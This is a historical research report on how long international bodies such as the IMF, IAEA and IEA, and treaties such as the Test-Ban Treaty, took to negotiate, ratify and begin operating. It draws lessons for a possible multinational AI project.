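The Fund was open in 1947, but the currency system it was meant to run was not yet working. Its members were supposed to make their currencies convertible, so that a foreigner who earned pounds by selling to Britain could change them into dollars. Britain had promised the Americans that it would do this within a year of their loan taking effect. It made the pound convertible in July 1947 and gave up after five weeks because its dollars were running out. *Sterling's Post-War Role and Lessons from the 1947 Convertibility Crisis* describes how the exchange controls of 1939 stayed in place after the war.

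The Fund had too little money to change this. Overby, the American director at the Fund, reported in a 1948 memorandum, *Policy with Regard to Use of Resources of the Fund*, that it had sold 506 million dollars' worth of currency in the first twelve months, nearly half of it to Britain. He added that the Fund had not been designed for deficits as large as Europe's. The United States was by then preparing the Marshall Plan, its far bigger programme of aid to Europe. In April 1948 the Fund's board decided that countries in the plan should buy dollars from the Fund only in exceptional cases. The Marshall Plan also took over European reconstruction from the Bank.

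The main European currencies became convertible only at the end of 1958, seventeen years after Pearl Harbor. That is the relevant end date if the Fund's purpose was a working system of convertible currencies rather than emergency loans.

Mikesell thinks the Fund and the Bank might never have existed if they had not been well advanced before the fighting stopped, because governments then had more pressing problems that neither could solve. The IMF's official history also describes the war as a brief opening, with too much suspicion and self-interest before and after it. Using that opening had drawbacks. The planners built for a stable world economy that did not yet exist, and the American public, having heard that the Fund and the Bank would deal with post-war finance, was baffled by the request for a British loan. In a poll of June 1946, only 10 per cent approved of the loan without reservation.

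### The trade organisation

The best evidence that the war gave governments an opening to build institutions is a third institution, the International Trade Organization, which missed it. White's first draft would have obliged members to start cutting their trade barriers within a year of joining, but the State Department was planning a separate trade body, so work on trade proceeded separately and more slowly. Governments were still drafting the organisation's charter in 1947, and that summer the Fund expected to sign a formal arrangement with it once it existed.

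Fifty-three countries signed the charter in Havana on 24 March 1948. Most governments waited for the United States to ratify it first, as they had in 1945. Congress never voted on it. At the end of 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking for its approval, and the charter never took effect.

The failure fits the idea that governments will accept in wartime what they refuse a few years later, but timing was not the only difference. Tariffs protected particular industries in every congressional district, while an exchange-rate fund faced no comparable opposition outside the banks. We can't tell from one failure how much each factor mattered.

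In October 1947, while the Havana charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO) was still unfinished, 23 governments concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of tariff cuts and rules meant to serve until the ITO was ready. It took effect provisionally on 1 January 1948. President Truman could accept it without a new vote because Congress had already given him the power to cut tariffs by agreement with other countries. Governments had to follow many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. GATT's staff formally worked for the interim commission preparing the ITO, and continued to do so for decades after the ITO had failed. The provisional arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

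## The International Atomic Energy Agency, 1945 to 1962

Unlike the trade organisation, whose charter 53 countries had signed, the first plan to put nuclear energy under international control failed before governments had a treaty to sign. President Eisenhower began a second, much less ambitious attempt in 1953, which led to the creation of the IAEA in July 1957. The agency took about two more years to apply its first checks on nuclear material, and large-scale inspection began only after 1970.

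### An authority that would own the reactors

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, six weeks after delegates in San Francisco had signed the UN Charter. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's official history, hardly any of them had known about the bomb. On 15 November the American, British and Canadian leaders suggested that the United Nations take up the problem. On 27 December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, on condition that it work under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946, according to a later United Nations record. That was less than six months after Hiroshima, but the commission was only a place to negotiate and had no power over any country's reactors.

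The American proposals began with a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had launched a public dam-building programme in Tennessee. Its report of March 1946 concluded that inspections alone could not prevent bomb-making while governments were free to run their own nuclear industries. The report recommended that an international authority own or operate every plant that produced fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The authority would also run all reactors except those the committee considered harmless, and license and inspect everything else.

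Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, presented a version of this in mid-June. His International Atomic Development Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and taking control of them. Baruch's important addition was that the authority could punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment.

The United States offered to stop making bombs, destroy the ones it had and share its knowledge, but only once the authority was working effectively. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first conclude a convention banning nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect. The commission would turn to controls only after that.

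Both plans required one side to act first and trust the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have handed over its mines and plants while the United States still had the only bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

Fischer doubts that Stalin would ever have accepted the American plan. Two weeks after Hiroshima he had put the head of his secret police in charge of building a Soviet bomb, and he did not intend to stop. The West would probably have led the new authority, and without the veto the Soviet Union could not have protected itself there. The United States also gave him little reason to trust it. While the commission was debating, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing even civilian nuclear know-how with other countries until effective safeguards existed.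 Later that year an American delegate proposed that the United States and its allies gain control of most of the world's uranium, and the United States, Britain and Canada began buying it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the team that tested the first bomb, thought Baruch's proposals unrealistic.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946, though some summaries say it vetoed the plan. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), sent home that evening records ten votes in favour of the commission's report and two abstentions, by the Soviet Union and Poland. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a newspaper report from the meeting, gives the same result.

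The ten votes approved a report recommending a treaty but did not create the authority. The commission sent the report to the Security Council the next day, and the Council was still discussing it on 14 February (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947).

Kihss was too hopeful in describing the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. According to the Australian cable, Gromyko also objected that the report did not place the control system firmly under the Security Council, and he still wanted the ban on weapons to come first. The two sides had been arguing about the order of steps since June. Gromyko did accept that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote. The Australians complained that he was asking the commission to abandon six months' work.

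In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered a different scheme, in which governments would run their own nuclear programmes, report on them and accept inspections. Fischer compares it with the system that many countries accepted twenty years later, except that the Soviet scheme would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected the controls as inadequate. Nobody can know how freely Stalin would have let inspectors move around, so it is unclear whether this was a missed chance.

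The commission held about 200 sessions and ended its work in 1949. That year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which many American officials had thought might take as long as twenty years. From then on it became increasingly doubtful that inspectors could find every hidden weapon, so the commission's original aim of abolishing nuclear weapons under international control became much harder to achieve.

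### Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower became president in January 1953, and Stalin died in March. On 12 August the Soviet Union tested what American officials believed to be a hydrogen bomb. A panel under Oppenheimer had urged the government to be frank with the public about the arms race, but the first drafts of a presidential speech described little except catastrophe. In September Eisenhower had a more hopeful idea. The nuclear powers would each contribute fissile material to a common pool, and an international agency would distribute it for peaceful uses.

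Eisenhower presented the idea to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He said the agency could start without the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would arouse. He still hoped it would lead to disarmament, because material in the pool could not be used in bombs, but he expected this to happen gradually.

The Soviet government first repeated its demand that everyone renounce nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Molotov also warned that spreading reactors would spread material for bombs. Gerard Smith, an American official, recalled having to tell Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov had the better technical information. When Soviet diplomats asked how the Americans proposed to stop the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

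On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet government that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. The General Assembly endorsed the proposal unanimously on 4 December 1954. Eisenhower had spoken for only one government, so the Assembly's vote is a better date for the commitment.

### From eight drafters to eighty-two

That December, Britain gave the Americans the first draft of a statute, and the Americans replied with their own. Early in 1955 the two countries began negotiating with France, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Belgium, and later Portugal. All of these except France were included because they produced uranium. The group planned to agree on the text and set up the agency before inviting other countries. Forethought now makes a similar case for a small founding group in AI.

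The Soviet Union agreed on 18 July 1955 to join the talks, and it promised the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs and reactor fuel. In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the group, bringing it to twelve countries. The twelve finished the statute in eight weeks, largely because they kept the structure of the eight-country draft.

Much of the argument was over seats on the Board of Governors, which would run the agency. India devised a formula that gave near-permanent seats to the five countries most advanced in nuclear technology and to the leading country in each region that the five did not cover. Nine of the twelve drafting countries got these seats and the other three would serve every other year, which gave the drafters a good reason to ratify.

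The American delegation supplied detailed text on safeguards, which are the records, reports and inspections used to check whether a country is diverting material to weapons. It took the text from agreements the United States was already signing with individual countries. India resisted and won wording that limited the agency's rights to what was relevant to the project in question.

Delegates from 82 states met in New York on 20 September 1956 to consider the agency's draft statute. They had until 2 October to propose amendments, and each amendment needed a two-thirds majority, which favoured the existing draft. Several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonial rule. Homi Bhabha of India objected that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" could dominate the countries the agency was helping, and the French and Swiss delegations had to find a compromise on surplus plutonium. The conference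 approved the statute on 23 October.

Six days later Israel invaded Egypt, and Britain and France followed. Soviet troops were also putting down the uprising in Hungary. A conference held a month later would probably have gone worse. States still continued to sign and ratify the statute, which entered into force on 29 July 1957, when 26 states had ratified it, including those whose ratification it required.

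A preparatory commission of 18 states had started work on 26 October 1956, the day the statute opened for signature. Paul Jolles, a Swiss diplomat, ran its staff, who worked seven days a week. They adapted many of the agency's financial and staff rules from those of UN bodies. In the summer of 1957 they moved into a music academy in Vienna. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, met in the city on 1 October, nine weeks after the statute took effect.

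Even then, the founders had overlooked that the Board had to submit the budget to the conference but could not exist until the conference had elected some of its members. The conference therefore held one short session to elect them and a second to approve the Board's proposals.

### Why the second attempt got through

Joining the agency required little of a government, whose only legal obligation was to pay its share of the agency's expenses. It had to accept safeguards only if it received help through the agency or asked for them. Governments kept their own reactors and mines. If the Board found that a country had broken its undertakings, it would report this to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The statute left out public ownership of the industry and the ban on vetoes, the parts of Baruch's plan that Soviet leaders had found hardest to accept.

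Governments also expected to gain from joining. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of international agreements and their lessons for AI, lists the agency's help with peaceful nuclear energy as an incentive to take part. The incentive was strongest in the mid-1950s. In August 1955, about 1,500 delegates at a UN scientific conference in Geneva heard that nuclear electricity was within reach. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission had already predicted power "too cheap to meter". At the end of the statute conference, the United States pledged the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235.

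The expectation of these benefits was enough to get the agency founded quickly, but few of them arrived through it. Britain pledged 20 kilograms to the pool, and almost none of the promised material reached Vienna. In *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, Fischer identifies four main tasks in Eisenhower's plan and finds that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon.

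The balance between the powers had changed too. In 1946 the United States was bargaining over its monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union was trying to break it. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb. American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians, and Washington and Moscow were soon competing to offer research reactors to other countries. An agency that promoted nuclear energy suited both governments. Fischer thinks Soviet agreement to it would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years.

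The American threat to go ahead alone may have helped, but the Soviet Union joined the talks only fourteen months later, when relations had also improved in other areas. The two attempts differed in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed. The narrower aims look the most important, because the Soviet Union had refused to give up ownership and the veto, and the statute didn't require it to give up either. A new leader in Moscow would have had much the same objections to the authority Baruch proposed.

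### The wait for inspections

The preparatory commission wrote little about safeguards because its members disagreed so widely about them. The disagreement continued in the Board, which met 84 times between October 1957 and the end of June 1958. It spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division. The Americans had insisted on an American director general, the former congressman Sterling Cole, although many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, remarked that the Cold War raged more violently in the Board than in the United Nations.

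The United States then undercut the agency it had proposed. By the end of 1959, Washington had made nuclear agreements with 42 countries, which could get reactors and fuel directly from the United States. Many members of Congress preferred to choose the recipients themselves and apply American safeguards.

The agency's worst setback came in 1958, when the United States agreed that EURATOM, the nuclear energy community of six Western European countries, could apply its own safeguards to American material. Cole protested to Eisenhower, and the American governor on the Board, Robert McKinney, warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The State Department thought it more important to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany to it. EURATOM also had a working safeguards system, which the agency lacked. The agreement kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western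 Europe until 1978.

The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tons of natural uranium that Canada had supplied to Japan. The Board approved its first general rules in 1961, and they covered only research reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts.

| Stage | Date | Months since Hiroshima (6 August 1945) | Months since Eisenhower's speech (8 December 1953) |
|---|---|---|---|
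| Commitment | 4 December 1954 | 112 | 12 |
| Founding text | 23 October 1956 | 135 | 34 |
| Legal start | 29 July 1957 | 144 | 44 |
| First operation: safeguards on uranium in Japan | 1959 | 161 to 173 | 61 to 73 |
| First general safeguards rules | 1961 | 185 to 197 | 85 to 97 |

The lead time to the first safeguards was thirteen or fourteen years from Hiroshima and five or six from the speech. Taking the Soviet test of August 1953 as the trigger would add only four months to the second figure. A stricter test is the first inspection of a reactor under the agency's own rules. That can't have happened before 1961, so it came at least fifteen years after Hiroshima and seven after the speech. (The agency's technical help started sooner. In 1958, 13 member states offered 140 fellowships for training.)

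The inspections the agency is now known for began later than any of these dates. Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* describes it as mainly a scientific and technical organisation for its first ten years. In 1963 the Soviet Union, which had called safeguards a capitalist web to hold back poorer countries, began to support them. Washington and Moscow now both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. More countries were getting it, and President Kennedy spoke of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s. The far-reaching inspections followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The treaty took effect in 1970, more than 24 years after Hiroshima.

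The agency's original statute already contained a legal basis for inspecting countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It came from Thailand's proposal at the 1956 conference to let any state ask the agency to apply safeguards to its own nuclear activities. The more cynical delegates thought the idea naive because they believed no sensible government would make such a request, and a drafting committee did not bother to say who would pay for the inspections.

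## How long treaties take to negotiate and to enter into force

The IAEA's statute entered into force nine months after its adoption, and the IMF's agreement took seventeen months. Both were quick compared with later treaties. In large samples, governments often take two years or more to negotiate a text, and ratification then takes several more years. Two arrangements went much faster. The International Energy Agency was set up thirteen months after the 1973 oil embargo, and a convention on reporting nuclear accidents took effect six months after the Chernobyl disaster.

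### How long governments bargain

Trade talks are the easiest to time because governments announce when talks open and when they succeed. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) used news reports to find both dates for 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. The talks lasted 28 months on average, with wide variation.

They then estimated that doubling the number of partners cuts the chance that talks will conclude at any given moment by about 36 per cent, and that drawing the partners from more than one region roughly halves it. Nine countries from several regions would therefore conclude talks at about a fifth of the rate of two neighbours. This estimate is for tariff agreements and can't simply be applied to an AI project, but it supports Forethought's preference for a small founding group.

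Worldwide trade rounds have also tended to take longer with more participants, though they are rougher evidence. The first, which produced the GATT, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, was still unfinished after 123 months when Moser and Rose wrote. The agenda also grew over those decades, so the rounds alone cannot show how much of the delay came from having more participants.

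The 28-month average covers only talks that produced an agreement. Between 1980 and 2020, 42 per cent of the trade negotiations that the United States began, and half of Canada's, ended without one. The two countries' 33 failed negotiations lasted at least 161 years in total, or almost five years each. A government opening negotiations does not know whether they will produce an agreement.

Governments can shorten negotiations by limiting how long a treaty lasts. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff's *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. This is probably because governments fight harder over a bad clause if they expect to live with it for decades. But governments may also put end dates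 on matters that are easier to settle anyway, in which case adding one to a hard negotiation might save less than half the time. The result still favours the interim treaty that Forethought proposes, though that would require a second negotiation later.

The source of the first proposal may also affect how long negotiations take. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, recorded the length of 170 negotiations, the number of states involved and the source of the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, tested several explanations for negotiation length on 168 agreements. When an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. It is hard to say whether organisations slow security talks down or take up security problems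 that states have failed to solve. An AI project with military uses would count as a security matter, so its supporters can't assume that a proposal from the United Nations would shorten the negotiations.

### The wait for ratifications

The best figures on the time from adoption to entry into force come from environmental treaties. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) tracks 51 of them, adopted between 1958 and 2018, up to October 2023. For the 49 with a date of entry into force, the median time was 4.4 years and the mean 4.7. The longest was 17.2 years, which matches the 1997 watercourses convention.

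Signing took very little of that time. The median signature came 35 days after adoption, while the median ratification came after 5.1 years. Urgency and political attention made ratification much faster for some treaties. Half of the states that ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change did so within 328 days of its adoption, whereas the watercourses convention took thirteen years to reach that point.

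Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured the time from a treaty's adoption to the day it took effect for each party. The study covered 61 treaties adopted after 1972 and 31 European parties, counting the European Community as one. The average was 4.2 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 years. Korula also cites an earlier count of 33 worldwide agreements over seven decades, which averaged 5.8 years.

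Korula had expected the communist governments of Eastern Europe to ratify faster because their parliaments did as they were told. Those governments averaged 4.1 years, against 4.3 for the European Community, and the difference was not statistically significant. Korula suggests that rivalry between ministries delayed ratification in the East about as much as parliaments did in the West. The treaty's subject made more difference, with treaties on air pollution and the ozone layer taking 2.5 years on average and those on rivers and seas 5.2. Korula attributes the shorter time for air and ozone treaties to press attention and lobbying. Some of the gap may also come from how the sample was chosen, because it could include a treaty adopted near the end of the period only if that treaty had taken effect quickly.

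A larger data set covers 255 environmental treaties opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000. In each of the first four years, a state that had not yet ratified a given treaty had about a 2 per cent chance of doing so. The chance then fell to about 1 per cent, and was close to zero after some fifteen years. The average treaty had 3 ratifications after one year, 8 after two and 17 after five. At that pace, a treaty that needs 15 ratifications waits four years, and one that needs 50 never takes effect. Many of the 255 dealt with one region's problems and interested few states elsewhere, so the averages understate how many ratifications a popular worldwide treaty can gain. But the large powers were not especially willing to ratify. By 2000 France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the treaties, the United States 74 and China 50.

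Diplomats seem to influence signature more than ratification. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, studied 52 worldwide treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and measured each state's part in the talks by the size of its delegation. They argue that diplomats who have helped to write a text, and traded concessions over it, become attached to it and press their governments to sign. Taking part made signature more likely but had no clear effect on prompt ratification, which depends on people at home who did not negotiate the treaty. Established Western democracies ranked highest for signature, and the new democracies of Eastern Europe for ratification. A burst of signatures, like the one on the terrorist-financing convention after 11 September 2001, is therefore weak evidence that a treaty will soon bind any state.

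Arms control is closer to what an AI treaty would involve. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, found that from 1976 to 2020 states were slower to join treaties that bound them strictly, and faster to join treaties that were precisely worded or delegated powers to an outside body. States with an active rival took longer, while alliance membership had at most a weak effect.

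In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) examined what share of signatories never ratify, using 128 arms control agreements. In their data, the share was 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, and 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They found no significant link between this share and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance rules, or whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral, though the share was slightly lower for agreements with tougher verification. The work came out of a two-day research sprint and deserves some caution, but its findings are consistent with Onderco and Vignoli's that outside inspectors do not seem to deter states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap between signing and ratifying. Their main example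 is the US Senate, which rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

### Fifteen treaties

The table gives the dates of fifteen well-known treaties and the consents each one needed.

| Treaty | Adopted | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Consents needed | Months from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 19 Dec 1966 | 27 Jan 1967 | 10 Oct 1967 | 5, including 3 named states | 10 |
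| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 Jun 1968 | 1 Jul 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 43, including 3 named states | 21 |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 22 May 1969 | 23 May 1969 | 27 Jan 1980 | 35 | 128 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 30 Apr 1982 | 10 Dec 1982 | 16 Nov 1994 | 60 | 151 |
| Nuclear accident notification | 26 Sep 1986 | 26 Sep 1986 | 27 Oct 1986 | 3 | 1 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 Sep 1992 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 65 | 56 |
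| Test-Ban Treaty | 10 Sep 1996 | 24 Sep 1996 | Not in force | 44 named states | 361 by October 2026 |
| Watercourses Convention | 21 May 1997 | 21 May 1997 | 17 Aug 2014 | 35 | 207 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 18 Sep 1997 | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 40 | 17 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 11 Dec 1997 | 16 Mar 1998 | 16 Feb 2005 | 55, with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 86 |
| International Criminal Court statute | 17 Jul 1998 | 17 Jul 1998 | 1 Jul 2002 | 60 | 47 |
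| Arms Trade Treaty | 2 Apr 2013 | 3 Jun 2013 | 24 Dec 2014 | 50 | 21 |
| Paris Agreement | 12 Dec 2015 | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 55, with 55% of world emissions | 11 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 7 Jul 2017 | 20 Sep 2017 | 22 Jan 2021 | 50 | 42 |
| High-seas treaty | 19 Jun 2023 | 20 Sep 2023 | 17 Jan 2026 | 60 | 31 |

The fourteen treaties in force took between one month and just over 17 years, with a median of about three years and a mean of 4.9. The median is shorter than Mazzega's 4.4 years, probably because famous treaties had governments' attention. Adding the Test-Ban Treaty at its present age raises the median only to 3.5 years, but it raises the mean to 6.6 years, and the mean will keep rising for as long as the treaty stays out of force. Most published averages leave out treaties that are not yet in force. Korula's sample, for example, omitted the Law of the Sea Convention, which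 in 1992 was ten years old and still short of the sixty ratifications it needed.

Medians are also less affected by errors in the data. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list by Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on intellectual property, gives 2009 as the year the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force. The United Nations gives the correct year, 1999, in its handbook. Across the list's nineteen treaties that have complete dates and cover subjects other than intellectual property, correcting that one entry lowers the mean wait from 3.4 to 2.9 years and the median from 1.9 to 1.8.

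Entry-into-force dates also don't always show when governments began applying an agreement. The Law of the Sea Convention was slow partly because industrialised countries disliked its rules on mining the seabed. In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote those rules, and they applied it provisionally from 16 November, less than four months later, when the convention took effect. A state that had consented to the agreement's adoption in the UN General Assembly was treated as applying it unless it wrote to the depositary to refuse. This reversed the usual rule, under which a state must act to join.

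### Who can block a treaty

Ratification thresholds explain some of the spread in the table. The nuclear weapons ban needed ratification by any fifty states. Honduras became the fiftieth on 24 October 2020 (Onderco 2020, *The nuclear ban treaty is coming into force. So what?*), and the ban took effect ninety days later (NTI, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*), although no state with nuclear weapons had joined. The Test-Ban Treaty has far more ratifications but is not in force because some of the 44 states it names have yet to ratify it.

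Suppose each of the 44 states had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would ratify is 0.95 to the power of 44, or about 10 per cent. Now suppose instead that a treaty needs ratification by any 60 of 190 states, and that each has only a 40 per cent chance of ratifying. About 76 would ratify on average, and the chance of reaching 60 is above 99 per cent. The second treaty is therefore much more likely to take effect, even though each state is less than half as likely to ratify it.

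The calculation leaves out the fact that governments watch one another. A country on a named list can wait for its rival to ratify first, and the rival can do the same. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified the Test-Ban Treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Some treaties weight states by size instead of naming those that must ratify. If a treaty requires a share T of some total, a single country can block it only if its own share exceeds 1 − T. Under Kyoto's 55 per cent rule, a country needed more than 45 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions to block the protocol, and none had that much. The United States, with about 36 per cent, then refused to ratify. The others held about 64 per cent, only 9 points more than required, so Russia, with about 17 per cent, could now block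 the protocol alone. It ratified in November 2004, reportedly in return for support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, according to Mazzega. The Paris Agreement counted the whole world's emissions. China and the United States had about 38 per cent of these, so even together they could not have blocked it.

In a student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, Diallo (2014) argues that states want a demanding threshold when they fear that others will enjoy a treaty's benefits without doing their share. Diallo coded 74 treaties by whether they required a simple number of ratifications or ratification by particular states or groups. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties named particular participants. A government can stop torturing people without waiting for its neighbours, but it may be foolish to give up nuclear tests alone. Parliaments also consider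 the threshold when they judge whether a treaty is worth joining.

To enter into force, the IAEA's statute required eighteen ratifications, including at least three from the five leading nuclear countries of the day, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The agency could not start without serious participants, but no single government could hold it up. A joint AI project could use the same clause for partners that can replace one another, such as several countries able to host data centres. The clause would not help with a partner the project can't do without, such as the only supplier of some machine, because that partner could block the project whatever the treaty's wording.

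### The International Energy Agency

On 17 October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers announced production cuts. Within days they stopped shipments to the United States. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled by January, and importing countries competed for the remaining supply.

In December Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed that the consumers cooperate. Thirteen governments met in Washington from 11 to 13 February 1974. Twelve of them set up a group to work out a common programme, and France, which preferred to deal with the producers directly, refused to join. The group had a draft by the autumn. On 15 November the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based forum of industrialised countries, created the agency as an autonomous body within the organisation. Three days later sixteen countries signed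 the Agreement on an International Energy Program, and the agency's governing board met for the first time.

The members promised to hold emergency reserves equal to 60 days of net oil imports, later raised to 90, and to prepare measures to cut consumption. If supplies to the group fell by 7 per cent, they would share their available oil. Sharing would begin once the secretariat found such a shortfall, unless a large majority of the board voted to stop it, so the members would not have to reach agreement during a crisis.

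Setting up the International Energy Agency within the OECD avoided much of the usual delay. The OECD already had offices, staff, a budget procedure and a committee on oil, whereas a new organisation would have needed its own treaty before it could hire anyone. OECD rules also let members abstain without blocking a decision, so the agency went ahead when France, Finland and Greece abstained. France joined in 1992.

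The signatories applied the agreement provisionally from 18 November 1974, as far as their existing laws allowed, so the agency did not have to wait for parliamentary approval. The agreement entered into force on 19 January 1976, after Congress had passed the American legislation in December 1975. By then the agency had been working for over a year.

It was also a bargain among countries that all imported oil or feared a shortage, and each expected to gain more from the others' reserves than it paid for its own. The embargo ended for the United States in March 1974, but prices stayed high, which kept governments interested.

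The agency's first operation is harder to date because its sharing scheme has never been used. The 1979 revolution in Iran pushed prices up again, but the group's shortfall never reached the level that would have triggered sharing. Members first released reserves together in January 1991, when the war over Kuwait began, more than seventeen years after the embargo. Such a scheme may do some good merely by being ready, as insurance does, and on that view the agency was working from its first winter, although by then it had shown only that it could collect promises and data.

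### The Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April. The delay left other governments less time to warn people about contaminated food and milk.

The silence gave diplomats an unusually specific problem to fix. On 5 May the leaders of the seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents. On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an early-warning system. A week later the IAEA's board decided to convene experts. They met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted two conventions, one on notification and one on assistance. The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the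 explosion.

| Stage | Energy agency | Months since the embargo (17 October 1973) | Notification convention | Months since Chernobyl (26 April 1986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 13 February 1974 | 4 | 21 May 1986 | 1 |
| Founding text | 18 November 1974 | 13 | 26 September 1986 | 5 |
| Legal start | 15 November 1974, by OECD decision | 13 | 27 October 1986 | 6 |
| First operation | January 1991, first joint release of reserves | 207 | Requires an accident | – |

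The notification convention took effect thirty days after three states had consented to it. A state could consent by signature alone if its constitution permitted, and three did so almost at once. The assistance convention had the same threshold and entered into force on 26 February 1987. With a threshold this low, a convention can enter into force quickly while binding very few governments. Low membership matters less for a reporting duty than for a disarmament treaty, because each additional party is useful even if other states do not join.

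The experts started from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on the reporting of accidents in 1985. Governments had been unwilling to make the guidelines binding before Chernobyl, but when they changed their minds, the agency's lawyers already had the substance ready.

The convention also imposed few obligations. After an accident that could affect other countries, a state must tell them, directly or through the agency, what happened, when and where, and then send them data on the release. It does not have to alter its reactors or admit inspectors. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which removed the most likely objection from the five nuclear powers. Under the assistance convention, a state may decline a request for help. The Soviet Union had an interest in showing that it would behave differently next time, and other governments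 wanted the prompt warning they had not received this time.

Governments took far longer to agree on a treaty about building and running reactors safely, which was a harder subject. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion. It needed 22 ratifications, 17 of them from countries with a reactor that had already operated, and entered into force on 24 October 1996. It requires members to report on their own plants and to answer one another's questions about them at review meetings.

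## Rules on terrorism after 11 September 2001

Seventeen days after al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed a list of duties on every member state. The list was much longer than the one in the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, which governments took five months to adopt after the Chernobyl explosion. Before the attacks, governments had negotiated a treaty against the financing of terrorism, but only four had ratified it by 11 September, and the Council acted without waiting for more ratifications.

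### Resolution 1373

The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on the night of 28 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting ran from 10.50 to 10.53 p.m., so the members must have settled the text in private beforehand.

The Council used Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as it had for the Yugoslav tribunal, so the resolution bound all 189 members at once. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, noted that Chapter VII also lets the Council punish a state that disobeys, by cutting off its trade or diplomatic relations or by military action.

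Unlike the tribunal, which had dealt with one war, Resolution 1373 named no country and had no end date, and much of it set requirements for national laws. Governments had to make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, with sentences that reflected the seriousness of the offence. They had to freeze the funds of terrorists and their helpers without delay, and stop anyone on their territory from offering them financial services. They also had to deny terrorists safe haven, help one another's investigators, and keep effective controls on borders and identity papers.

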